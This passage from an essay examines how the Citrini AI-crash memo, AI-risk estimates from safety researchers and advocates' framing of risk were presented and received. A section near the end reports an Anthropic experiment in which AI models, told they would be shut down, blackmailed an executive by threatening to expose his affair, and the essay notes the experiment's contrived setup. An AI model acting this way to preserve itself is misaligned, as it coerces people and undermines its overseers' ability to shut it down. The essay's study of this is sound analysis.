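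The timing doesn't settle whether the memo caused the fall. A few hours before New York opened, S&P 500 futures were down 0.22 per cent, and Edwards (2026) blamed the tariffs in *Stocks sell off*. The index then opened flat and briefly rose before it dropped. At midday Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, wrote that the immediate cause was "said to be" the Citrini report. By then the memo had been online since the day before, though it was still spreading. The S&P 500 had also fallen further, by 1.6 per cent, on 12 February, when investors had the same fears about AI but the memo had not yet been published, as Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. The memo probably made an existing sell-off worse, especially for the companies it named, but nobody can say how much of Monday's 1 per cent fall was due to it.

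### What the authors believed and what they owned

The preface gave no probability for the scenario. Five days after publication, van Geelen put it at "maybe 10, 15 percent" on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast (transcribed in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*, 2026). He said his own expectations were probably much closer to those of his critics, and he thought a disruption on this scale would more likely take five to fifteen years than the memo's two or three. He had written for investors, who in his view don't mind if nine scenarios out of ten are wrong as long as the tenth makes them money.

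The label "not a prediction" is consistent with a probability of 10 to 15 per cent, but a reader couldn't infer that number from it. Many people would take "tail risk" to mean one chance in fifty or less. The middle of the range is about one in eight, the chance of tossing three heads in a row, which is high for an economic collapse. Printing the number would have made the memo clearer, though it might have frightened some investors more than the vague phrase did.

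A presenter may have a financial motive for being vague about how likely a scenario is. An investor can bet against a company by *selling short*, which means borrowing its shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. Someone who did this before publishing a frightening scenario would gain if readers overestimated its chances. Fahrutdinov writes in *"Alchemist" who earned 200%* that van Geelen told Bloomberg Citrini had no short positions in DoorDash, American Express or the software company ServiceNow, all of which fell after appearing in the memo. The firm's portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet and other companies that stood to benefit from AI. If his account is right, a general crash would have cost him money, although Nvidia would benefit if AI kept improving quickly, as the memo assumes.

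Shah was also chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management, and neither Das nor Fahrutdinov reports what Shah or Lotus held. Van Geelen recommended some short positions in March, as Longport's *AI Doomsday Institution Strikes Again* recounts, but he was hedging against a continued war with Iran, so this is not evidence about what he owned in February.

Both men also gained attention. Citrini sells subscriptions and had more than 119,000 subscribers on Substack, a newsletter platform. Van Geelen said the memo had 30 million views, and told Bloomberg that he wouldn't have made it free if he had known shares would react. Shah's biography on the page for the Hidden Forces podcast episode *Why History Can't Prepare Us for What's Coming* includes the fact that the series "moved markets". None of this suggests that they wanted a sell-off, but it means that an author can profit from a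 scenario without owning any shares.

If the dam engineer had money in a company that makes sirens, she should say so on her leaflet. Printing the odds would also help, because householders could then decide about sirens without guessing at her motives.

### From the past tense to the future

The memo describes the crisis as if it were over: "Coding agents had collapsed the barrier to entry for launching a delivery app." A journalist summarising this has to change the tense, since 2028 has not happened yet. The safe way is to write "in the scenario, coding agents collapse the barrier". Lichtenberg often used the future tense and a verb of forecasting instead: companies "will lay off white-collar workers", Citrini "forecasts", and AI "will first wipe out travel booking platforms, Citrini predicted".

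He also called the memo a "thought exercise" and its 2028 "fictional", so a careful reader of his article could tell that it described a hypothetical scenario. But the headline described van Geelen as someone who "warns of the 2028 AI crisis nobody sees coming", which implies that the crisis is coming.

Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, wrote that Citrini had "indicated" that AI advances could lead to 10 per cent unemployment. Her "could" is accurate, but "indicated" makes it sound as though the firm had learned this from data. Das, by contrast, put "scenario, not prediction" in her headline. Reporters had earlier treated AI 2027 much as Horner treated the memo, but AI 2027 had at least presented itself as a forecast.

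Van Geelen's earlier comments had made the mistake easier to make. In April 2025 he told the Hidden Forces podcast that a "sword of Damocles" was hanging over the white-collar employee. A reporter who remembered this could reasonably think the memo was a more dramatic version of what he expected. Van Geelen complained on Odd Lots that people had ignored the disclaimers, but he also said that for a wide audience he would name industries instead of companies and would probably write an optimistic piece, because he is an optimist.

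### Can anyone refute a scenario?

Within days Citadel Securities, a market maker in shares and bonds, published a reply by Frank Flight. Fortune (2026) reported that he "systematically debunks" the doomsday scenario. That sounds odd, because the memo had said the scenario was not a prediction. Whether Flight and other critics misread the memo depends on which part they were attacking.

Van Geelen and Shah supposed that AI would keep improving at its recent pace and that companies would quickly put it to use, then described what would follow for spending, credit and jobs. An engineer's flood drill isn't refuted by showing that the concrete is sound, though she can still be wrong about where the water would go. Similarly, showing that the memo's assumptions are unlikely doesn't refute it, but critics can fairly dispute whether the consequences would follow from them.

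The economist Paul Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* disputes the memo's argument. Krugman accepts that AI might wreck whole industries, as streaming wrecked video rental shops, but can't think of a case in which this kind of disruption caused a general economic crisis. Workers and investors who lose out will spend less, but if AI makes production cheaper, prices fall and everyone else can afford more, so he sees no reason why total spending should drop. He allows an exception if the losers are deep in debt, because they might then cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, but he says there is no evidence that they have such debts.

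The owners and customers of the machines do spend money, so the memo's remark that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods is irrelevant. Krugman may still be too confident. Suppose AI shifts $100 of income from a laid-off analyst to a company's shareholders. If she would have spent $90 of it and they spend $60, total spending falls by $30 unless lower prices or government spending make up the difference. Debt could make the fall larger, and the memo's last step relies on mortgages and software loans. So the two sides disagree about how much the winners would spend and how much the losers owe, and economists could investigate both questions without deciding how likely the scenario is.

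One of the podcast's hosts suggested that if AI made the country richer and kept inflation low, the government could afford to support people who lost their jobs, as it did during the pandemic. Van Geelen agreed and said this was a reason to work out in advance what officials should watch for. His answer is sensible, but it undercuts the memo's claim that the spiral has "no natural brake".

Citadel's best-known line, "recursive capability doesn't imply recursive adoption", is an objection to the supposition. Even if AI helps to improve itself, companies may take it up slowly. Van Geelen called this "extremely true" but thought it was incomplete. Nobody had to decide to adopt spellcheck, because it arrived inside word processors people already used. Similarly, the number of companies using AI could level off while each relied on it more and more.

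Other critics pointed out that advertisements for software jobs had risen 11 per cent in a year. Van Geelen answered that these included jobs for engineers who build AI. He could have added that the memo's crisis follows a boom, so both he and his critics would expect healthy figures in early 2026. The rebuttal he rated highest came from the investor Gavin Baker, who said that the world is short of the electricity and chips needed for such rapid progress.

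Arguments like Baker's and Citadel's don't refute a scenario, but they are still relevant to the memo. Van Geelen thought there was a 10 to 15 per cent chance of something like the memo's crisis happening, and evidence about chips or adoption bears on whether that is too high. Many people were also treating the memo as a forecast by then, and they needed to hear why it was unlikely to come true. A critic would be misreading the memo only if he thought that showing the crisis to be improbable proved the memo wrong.

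### Were the sellers fooled?

Investors may have sold because they took the memo for a forecast and believed it. Or they may have understood that it was a scenario, decided that something like it was slightly more likely than they had thought, and sold some shares. The second response would be reasonable even though the memo contained no new facts, because a fund manager who had never connected office jobs with mortgage defaults could learn from seeing the connection spelled out.

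The size of the fall favours the second explanation. If the S&P 500 peaks at about 8,000 and then loses 38 per cent, it ends up near 4,960, which is 28 per cent below its level just before the sell-off. If investors otherwise expected the index to stay where it was, raising their estimate of the chance of the crash by *x* percentage points should lower the index by about 0.28*x* per cent. An increase of only 3.7 points, for example from 5 per cent to just under 9, would explain the whole of Monday's fall.

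By the same arithmetic, shares would have fallen about 3 to 4 per cent if investors had previously ignored the danger and then adopted van Geelen's own estimate of a 10 to 15 per cent chance of a 28 per cent loss. They fell 1 per cent, and tariffs caused some of that. On average, then, investors did not take the memo more seriously than van Geelen did.

The average doesn't show how individual investors reacted. A few may have panicked while most did nothing, and some who understood the memo perfectly may have sold because they expected others to panic. The larger falls in DoorDash and American Express also have more than one possible explanation. A 7 per cent fall could reflect a modest change in the perceived odds of a scenario that would destroy most of a company's value, or it could result from a handful of frightened sellers in a nervous market. Deciding between these explanations would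 require a survey of the people who sold.

What little is known about how professionals talked suggests they knew the memo was a scenario. Sosnick described it on the Monday itself as a report that "offers a scenario", and research firms told the podcast's hosts that clients kept asking about "the Citrini scenario". On Tuesday, when corrections could have circulated, the Dow regained 0.8 per cent. But American Express slipped another 0.3 per cent, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Decline on Week Start* (2026). Investors who had sold it because they misread the memo would have had a reason to buy it back, though one company's share price on one day is weak evidence.

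Krugman compared the episode with Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938 in the form of news reports about a Martian invasion. In his telling, thousands of Americans panicked, packed churches and fled their homes, although the programme occasionally reminded them that it was a drama. Media historians, including Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. A ratings service that telephoned households that evening found only about 2 per cent of them listening. Newspapers were losing advertising to radio, which gave them a motive to make broadcasters look irresponsible. Some listeners were frightened, but the evidence for a nationwide panic is weak.

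Claims that an audience was fooled deserve some suspicion, because people enjoy hearing them. Krugman wrote only that the memo may have played a role in the Dow's fall. Fahrutdinov wrote that van Geelen had "triggered one of the most remarkable stock market crashes in recent times", which exaggerates a 1 per cent fall. The more useful part of Krugman's comparison is about the audience's mood, because nervous people can act on a story without mistaking it for news. Americans in 1938 were living through a depression and could see a war coming, and investors in February 2026 were already nervous about tariffs, Iran and AI.

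### The scenario since February

In June 2026 American unemployment was 4.2 per cent. KPMG (2026) warned that it had fallen because many people had stopped looking for work, and that recent graduates were struggling. But unemployment was far below the 10.2 per cent in the memo's scenario. For it to rise that high through office jobs alone, about one office worker in eight would have to lose a job and fail to find another. That month Citrini (2026) told its subscribers in *Macro Memo* that it remained "medium-term bullish on the US economy and US equities".

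At the end of 2026, it is too early to say that the scenario has failed. In the scenario, share prices start to fall only after October 2026, and the shock that makes everything worse comes in late 2027. The memo's date is still eighteen months away. If the scenario has not come true by then, the result will be the one van Geelen thought 85 to 90 per cent likely.

People can bet on the question at Kalshi, an American prediction market. When van Geelen appeared on the podcast in February, the price implied an 11.6 per cent chance. By mid-June it implied 29 per cent, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), though people had traded less than $1,000 in the previous day, too little to give the price much weight. The contract also measures something else. It pays out if at least three of five things happen before July 2028:

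- unemployment goes above 10 per cent;
- the S&P 500 falls by more than 30 per cent;
- house prices in major cities fall by more than 10 per cent in a year;
- workers' share of national income drops below half;
- consumer prices fall over a year.

The crash in the memo would narrowly miss the second condition, because Kalshi measures the fall from the index's February level, not its later peak. None of the five conditions mentions AI, so a severe recession that began with an oil shock or a trade war could meet three of them, and news outlets would presumably report that the Citrini scenario had come true.

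## Advocates who argue from dangers they think less likely

Van Geelen gave his odds five days after publishing his scenario, when share prices had moved. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, included his odds in the warning itself. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely saw this as either a blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear.

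Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10 or 20 per cent chance doesn't expect it to happen but thinks it likely enough to act on. When she reports that figure, she believes what she says. An advocate who mainly fears one danger may lead with another because it persuades people better. A speaker may also warn of a danger he privately thinks negligible. Any of these people could say "AI could kill millions of people", so a listener can't tell from the sentence which of them is talking.

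### Reading a 10 per cent warning

Hubinger's post was clearer than most. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He used "could" for what his colleagues believe and gave a number only for himself. The Gulf Daily News reported that he also called the risk from existing models low. He had drawn the same distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted in November 2025 under his username, evhub. There he described most current models as "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about later ones.

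Two months after Hubinger's post, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave a more alarming estimate. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as giving a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will stop people from living normally within a year, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attributes the same sentence to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board. This is probably a mistake, because Wennerberg had quoted it from Shlegeris five days earlier, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives a different figure for Christiano.

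Estimates of this kind are hard to compare. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites a survey in which 272 researchers estimated the chance of a catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

| Who | What might happen | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Within a year | Maybe 20% |
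| Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Researchers surveyed | AI's dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe | By 2030 | 12% |

Hubinger's 10 per cent, spread evenly over ten years, comes to about 1 per cent a year. A reader who mistook the 10 per cent for a yearly figure would calculate a 65 per cent chance of extinction within the decade. Hubinger and Coxon said they agreed, but Coxon's decade ends in 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036.

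Reporters can drop the condition from an advocate's estimate as easily as they did with Imperial's epidemic model. Christiano told an audience that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. Wilkins opened his article by writing that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" over the next year or so, which presented Christiano's estimate for the most reckless course as the best case.

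Christiano also told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. Someone who thinks doom improbable can say much the same thing, even though it sounds like a prediction of doom. A 40-year-old American has roughly a 3 per cent chance of dying from all ordinary causes in the next ten years. If she thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody in that time, she must consider it her most likely cause of death, even though she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it won't happen.

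Axios suggests that people inside a laboratory can use "10 per cent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about the stakes, since hardly anyone would accept that risk from an aircraft, but less fair about the evidence. Boeing could base its figure on decades of crash records, whereas Hubinger has no such record for superintelligent machines and must rely on his judgement. He could make this clearer by saying how much his estimate might change in a year, but even an uncertain 10 per cent is a reason for alarm.

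### Are the warnings marketing?

There is an obvious reason to suspect that AI companies don't believe their own warnings. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, and Hubinger wrote a few weeks before a planned share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Wennerberg cites the technology critic Paris Marx, who calls apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products and minimises more ordinary harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown just as opposition to data centres was growing.

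Lennard argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms AI already does, whether or not the executives believe what they say. Soares makes the reverse complaint about emphasis, that people who fear extinction talk about data centres instead, and both could be right about different people.

A motive doesn't prove that a warning is insincere. A company that sells sirens profits from a dam engineer's warning whether or not she believes it. The evidence suggests that Hubinger is sincere. He first wrote his 2025 essay for Anthropic's staff and adapted it for the public a month later. Someone inventing a fear for investors would have little reason to argue for it at length among colleagues. There is less evidence about the chief executives. Axios reports that almost every AI leader it asks in private names a frightening risk without hesitation, but those leaders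 know they are talking to journalists. Lennard notes that AI shares fell amid the September warnings, which would make the warnings poor marketing, but they may still have been intended as marketing.

Many people judge sincerity by behaviour. Wilkins asks why anyone who believed such things wouldn't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". A researcher may stay because she thinks her company is more careful than the rival that would replace it. That may be a bad reason to stay, but she can hold it and still believe in the danger. Wennerberg presumes that the researchers are sincere and asks why they struggle to convince people of it. He thinks Hubinger reported possible extinction as if it were a fun fact, while Shlegeris surrounded it with dry qualifications. Few people doubt the sincerity of the Stop AI protesters, some of whom chained themselves to OpenAI's gates,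 and whose posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL".

If audiences treat passion as a sign of sincerity, they reward advocates for leaving out the odds. A protester who privately put the risk at 20 per cent would be claiming far more than she believed if her poster omitted that figure, yet people would be more convinced that she meant it.

### Leading with the danger that persuades

A suspicion that an advocate is hiding her main fear is hard to confirm. Nearly all the AI leaders Axios questions in private say they worry most about someone using AI to make a killer pathogen. An executive who talks to a senator about bioweapons may therefore be describing his main fear, even though Axios calls this outcome plausible rather than likely. Soares writes in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that some people have urged those who fear superintelligence to talk instead about job loss,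 bioterrorism or the water that cools data centres. He names none of these people, and a campaigner who objects to data centres' water use may in fact be worried about water.

A few people have described their own reasons. One organiser at PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of advanced AI, explained in the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (a 2025 post by Soares) that he had once hoped to recruit people on any grounds. He expected them to start worrying about extinction later, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. So PauseAI sent its material to a Facebook group of 80,000 people called Artists Against Generative AI, and got no response. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. After thinking it over for about a year, he decided that the group should put extinction at the front of everything it does.

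PauseAI could recruit the artists without telling them anything false. It could say that generative AI threatened their livelihoods, and an artist who joined could easily find out what else the group wanted. The plan would have become deceptive if the organisers had denied their other aim or had expected recruits never to learn of it. The plan's failure shows little about honesty, and little about persuasion because it was one group's experience with a few campaigns.

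A French think tank that briefs officials on AI removed the page on risks from its website because somebody argued that the site would look more institutional without it. Its head now thinks this was a mistake. He also describes a joint submission that about ten organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific risk. Its drafters wanted it to gain them access to officials, and worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. The think tank hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

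The drafters' reason was sensible, and a letter requesting a meeting needn't contain the whole argument. But an official who read about "unacceptable risks" and agreed could have been thinking of deepfakes, and the organisations would then have had his support for a position he hadn't considered.

### Is silence about the larger danger a lie?

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, colleagues at the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people in AI safety who privately thought that all progress towards AGI should stop but publicly promoted something milder, because they expected politicians to dismiss anyone who asked for a halt. These people avoided saying anything false, but Leahy and Alfour call the practice lying because it predictably leaves others with false beliefs. They add that it is lying for personal gain if the speaker does it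 to gain influence.

Their main example was *responsible scaling policies*, in which an AI company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Some people endorsed these policies loudly and mentioned only in private that a saner world would stop. Leahy and Alfour say politicians and others then told the two of them that they were in the minority, and that most people in AI safety thought it was acceptable for companies to carry on.

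A reader named Daniel objected that most people would call this misleading, not lying. He also argued that campaigning for one's second choice isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and she deceives nobody unless she is dishonest elsewhere about preferring $20.

Daniel is right about the word "lying", at least on definitions like Stokke's, which require the speaker to say something she believes is false. His example works because everyone knows that campaigners ask for what they can get. A voter who hears "$15" doesn't conclude that the campaigner would refuse $20. Politicians in 2023 had no such knowledge about AI experts. An expert who said that scaling policies were a good step was like the campaigner asking for $15. An expert who called them a reasonable middle way between a reckless race and an extreme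 pause was like a campaigner saying that $20 is too much. If he privately wanted the pause, he was lying about his own view.

Leahy and Alfour's better point is that when many experts keep quiet about their views, they can together mislead people about what experts think. Suppose that 60 out of 100 experts would stop AGI research if they could, but 50 of those 60 speak publicly only about scaling policies. A legislator who counts public statements will find 10 experts for stopping and may assume that the other 90 are against it. If he does, he has the balance of opinion backwards, even though no one has told him anything false. Each silent expert also makes it harder for the 10 who speak, because they look more eccentric.

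It is unclear how common this is. The French think tank searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that fewer than 1 per cent described a threat to humanity's existence, although about 7 per cent raised wider concerns about losing control of AI. Its head interprets this as self-censorship. That may be partly right, but most of those organisations probably worry more about other things, and a count of submissions can't show what the organisations left out.

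### Courage and tact

Soares objects to the same silence but says less about what to call it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people to say what they believe plainly and without embarrassment. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that self-improving AI could wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

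Soares and Yudkowsky give four reasons against raising lesser dangers first. Listeners notice when an argument seems off and stop trusting the speaker. They also respond better to frank talk about superintelligence than people expect. A law against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. And there may be too little time to lead the public from familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones.

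Only the first of these concerns honesty, and it needs some qualification, because people are not especially good at spotting liars. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed the experiments in 2006 and found that people judged about 54 per cent of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50. But Soares also has in mind a mismatch between the danger and the remedy, which listeners can notice even if they can't tell when someone is lying. He thinks this hurt SB 1047, a Californian bill that, in his summary, more or less asked AI companies for annual safety reports. If its supporters believed that everyone might die, a politician could wonder why they were asking for reports.

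The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction, and one of them took the veto as proof that the advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson, that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a young industry, though he admits that the evidence fits both views.

Soares offers the reception of his book as better evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements; five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. Soares also reports that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The qualified endorsement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who wrote that he was sceptical that AI's current course would lead to human extinction but still wanted precautions. This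 suggests that serious people will listen to a blunt argument, even some who doubt its conclusion, though a gentler argument might have done at least as well with them.

People often argue that AI deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is tiny, because the consequences would be so large. Soares also objects to this argument when it comes from people who believe the danger is substantial. They are understating their own view to sound reasonable, which misinforms the listener about what they think. The same argument would be honest from someone who really put the chance at one in a thousand.

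The appeal may also fail to persuade. A commenter on the post pointed out that people hear such arguments all the time and have learned to ignore them. Philosophers call the extreme case *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify handing it over. Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent is high enough to be worrying without enormous stakes, so an advocate who shares it weakens their case by calling the risk tiny.

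Critics in the same discussion defended some tact. Shlegeris agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their concerns, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it. He tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the claim that AI might seize power. Another participant, who put the risk closer to 25 per cent, said he couldn't honestly declare that the race was ridiculous and should stop, because a badly designed halt might make things worse. He compared calling for a stop to Iranians wanting the Shah gone without asking what would replace him. Blunter words would have misrepresented his view, which was itself cautious.

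A newcomer with a degree in biomedicine argued for a different order of topics. He wrote that people stare blankly if you begin with software that could take the planet apart, but may listen if you start with jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power. This order is harmless if the speaker believes the early points and intends to reach the later ones. A teacher who orders her lessons for similar reasons can count on reaching the later topics. An advocate with one ten-minute meeting can't, and the listener may act on the first topic alone.

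Soares leaves more room for tact than his talk of cowardice suggests. He says courage is about the content of a statement, not its tone, and that advocates can work with officials wherever their interests overlap. A coalition against unsafe AI could therefore include people who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction, as long as neither group pretends to share the other's reasons. His coauthor applied a similar standard to examples when he refused to replace his extinction story with a more believable one about a pandemic that didn't support the same conclusion.

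### Being effective and being honest

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told the magazine *Discover* that scientists face a "double ethical bind". They must tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but as human beings they also want to reduce the danger of disastrous climate change, which requires public support and therefore news coverage. So, he said, they "have to offer up scary scenarios", make simple, dramatic statements and mention few of their doubts. He said each scientist must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

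Critics have often quoted the remarks without that last sentence, and without it he seems to recommend trading honesty away. With it, he is describing a pressure and hoping that scientists can resist it. Even so, a scientist who makes "little mention" of her doubts may already have failed to be honest, whatever she hopes. Schneider later suggested that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty in short interviews, and give the caveats in longer articles and books. This works better for doubts about a single danger than for a hidden ranking of several, because listeners won't learn from a metaphor for biological risk that the speaker is more afraid of something else.

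The philosopher Stephen John goes further than Schneider. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he argues against requiring scientists who address the public to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Laypeople usually can't assess the evidence, so they need a scientist's public claims to meet the high standards of her scientific community. Her private opinion matters much less. Openness can even mislead people who misunderstand how research works. After hackers released emails between climate scientists in 2009, some readers who expected scientists never to quarrel or discuss tactics wrongly concluded that the findings were unsound.

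John's reasoning suits someone like Stella, who passes on well-supported findings that she can't bring herself to believe. It fits an AI advocate less well, because the field has no settled finding about extinction. Experts' estimates run from about 1 per cent to over 90 per cent, and the advocate's own judgement is a large part of what she offers. To follow John, she could report that range. He lets a scientist leave out her opinion only if the evidence decides what she says, so his argument gives the advocate no reason to pick a danger for its appeal.

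### A blackmail experiment in the briefing room

A laboratory demonstration seems to avoid these problems, because the advocate can show an official what an AI did instead of describing what she fears. The head of the French think tank uses one in all his presentations to policymakers. He thinks it is the best available research for showing that the most advanced models could be dangerously misaligned.

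The demonstration comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025. Its researchers gave AI models control of an invented company's email account. In the best-known version, the model reads that an executive will shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and models from several other companies did so in about 80 per cent or more.

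The researchers acknowledged that they had built the situation so that the model had few ways to protect itself except blackmail, and had put the important facts unnaturally close together. They knew of no case in which a model had behaved like this in ordinary use. The models might also have recognised that they were being tested. When the researchers asked Claude to consider first whether the situation was a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

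The experiment supports the claim that models from several companies will do serious harm under certain pressures, although nobody told them to. This deserves an official's attention because the companies had tried to train such behaviour out of them. But an official who sees only the 96 per cent figure may think that AI models in ordinary office use blackmail nearly everyone who tries to replace them. A presenter can prevent this misunderstanding and keep the force of the example by adding one sentence: "The researchers designed this test to make blackmail tempting, and they hadn't seen it happen outside the laboratory."

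Officials also often ask the think tank's head whether alarming news about AI is just hype. He answers that Anthropic is very good at marketing and that people have somewhat inflated the models' abilities, but that the trend is real. A presenter who volunteers the experiment's weaknesses can give the same kind of answer before anyone asks, and is better placed when an official later reads the paper.

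### One briefing in three wordings

Suppose an adviser has ten minutes with a senator whose committee deals with biological threats. She thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that people lose control of AI within ten years and that many die as a result. She gives a 3 per cent chance to a pandemic that somebody creates with AI's help. She wants inspectors to test powerful models before companies use them, even internally, and she expects the senator to find pathogens easier to accept. She might say any of the following:

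- **Wording A:** "What frightens me most about AI is that terrorists could use it to make a new pathogen. Please require outside tests."
- **Wording B:** "Terrorists could use AI to make a new pathogen. I'd put the chance of a disaster at 3 per cent over ten years. Please require outside tests."
- **Wording C:** "My biggest worry is that companies will lose control of AI, and I put that at 15 per cent over ten years, though experts disagree widely. I'd like to start with a smaller danger, pathogens, at 3 per cent, because your committee can act on it now. Outside tests would help with both."

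| Wording | What the senator will believe about the danger | What he will believe about the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pathogens are the gravest risk from AI; he has no idea how likely they are | She fears pathogens most, which is false |
| B | Pathogens are a 3 per cent risk, and probably the main one | She fears pathogens most, though she hasn't said so |
| C | There are two risks, and the larger is in dispute | She fears loss of control most, and has chosen to begin elsewhere |

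With A, the adviser lies about herself, even if everything she says about pathogens is true. B contains only true statements, but the senator will assume that an expert with ten minutes would use them to discuss the worst danger she knows. He is therefore likely to be misled about her ranking, and the error affects what he does. Suppose a cheap law that tests models only for biological knowledge would remove a third of the pathogen risk, which is one percentage point. Inspecting companies' internal models would cost more but would also remove a fifth of the risk of losing control, which is three points. After B, the senator has good reason to choose the cheap law, and the adviser can't explain why that choice is wrong without mentioning the danger she left out.

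C also carries a risk, because the senator may decide that she is an alarmist and discount what she says about pathogens, which he would otherwise have believed. If she fears this, she can still use B honestly in some settings. At a hearing on biological weapons, nobody will take her answer for a complete list of her worries. In an open meeting about AI, she could keep B and add "this isn't the danger that worries me most", so that the senator can ask what is.

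## Experiments on how people read scenarios

A householder who reads an unlabelled leaflet can infer that the dam will probably fail, and a senator can infer that his adviser fears pathogens most. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1970s that bear on whether real people draw such conclusions. They found early on that people who imagine an event tend to think it more likely afterwards, which weakens the defence that something was only a scenario.

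### Imagining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter's victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined Ford's did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season match, but they didn't predict a better season record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, which made no further difference.

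Carroll attributed the result to the *availability heuristic*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's name for judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The students had learned nothing new about the candidates, and they knew the victory was imaginary because they had been asked to imagine it. So the engineer's flood drill may leave people thinking a failure is more likely than they did before, even though she never asserted that it was.

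Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same effect when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested. They then told some homeowners in Tempe, Arizona, about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. When the cable company later offered the service, about 47 per cent of those who had imagined the benefits subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of those who had only heard about them. This is impressive because the homeowners were spending their own money. But imagining the benefits may have made them want cable more without making them think they were more likely to get it.

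In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, reprinted 2012), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease spreading on campus. Some students were told it caused familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, and others that it caused obscure ones such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to. An extinction story that readers can't picture might therefore make extinction seem less likely to them, so Yudkowsky and Soares were probably wise, as persuaders, to slow down the rise of Sable, the AI in their story.

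These were mostly small studies of students, and they predate *preregistration*, the practice of publishing hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Sherman and colleagues cite six earlier papers that found some form of the basic effect, so it is probably real, but its usual size is uncertain.

### Adding detail

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman published studies of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than its outcome alone. They described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85 per cent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

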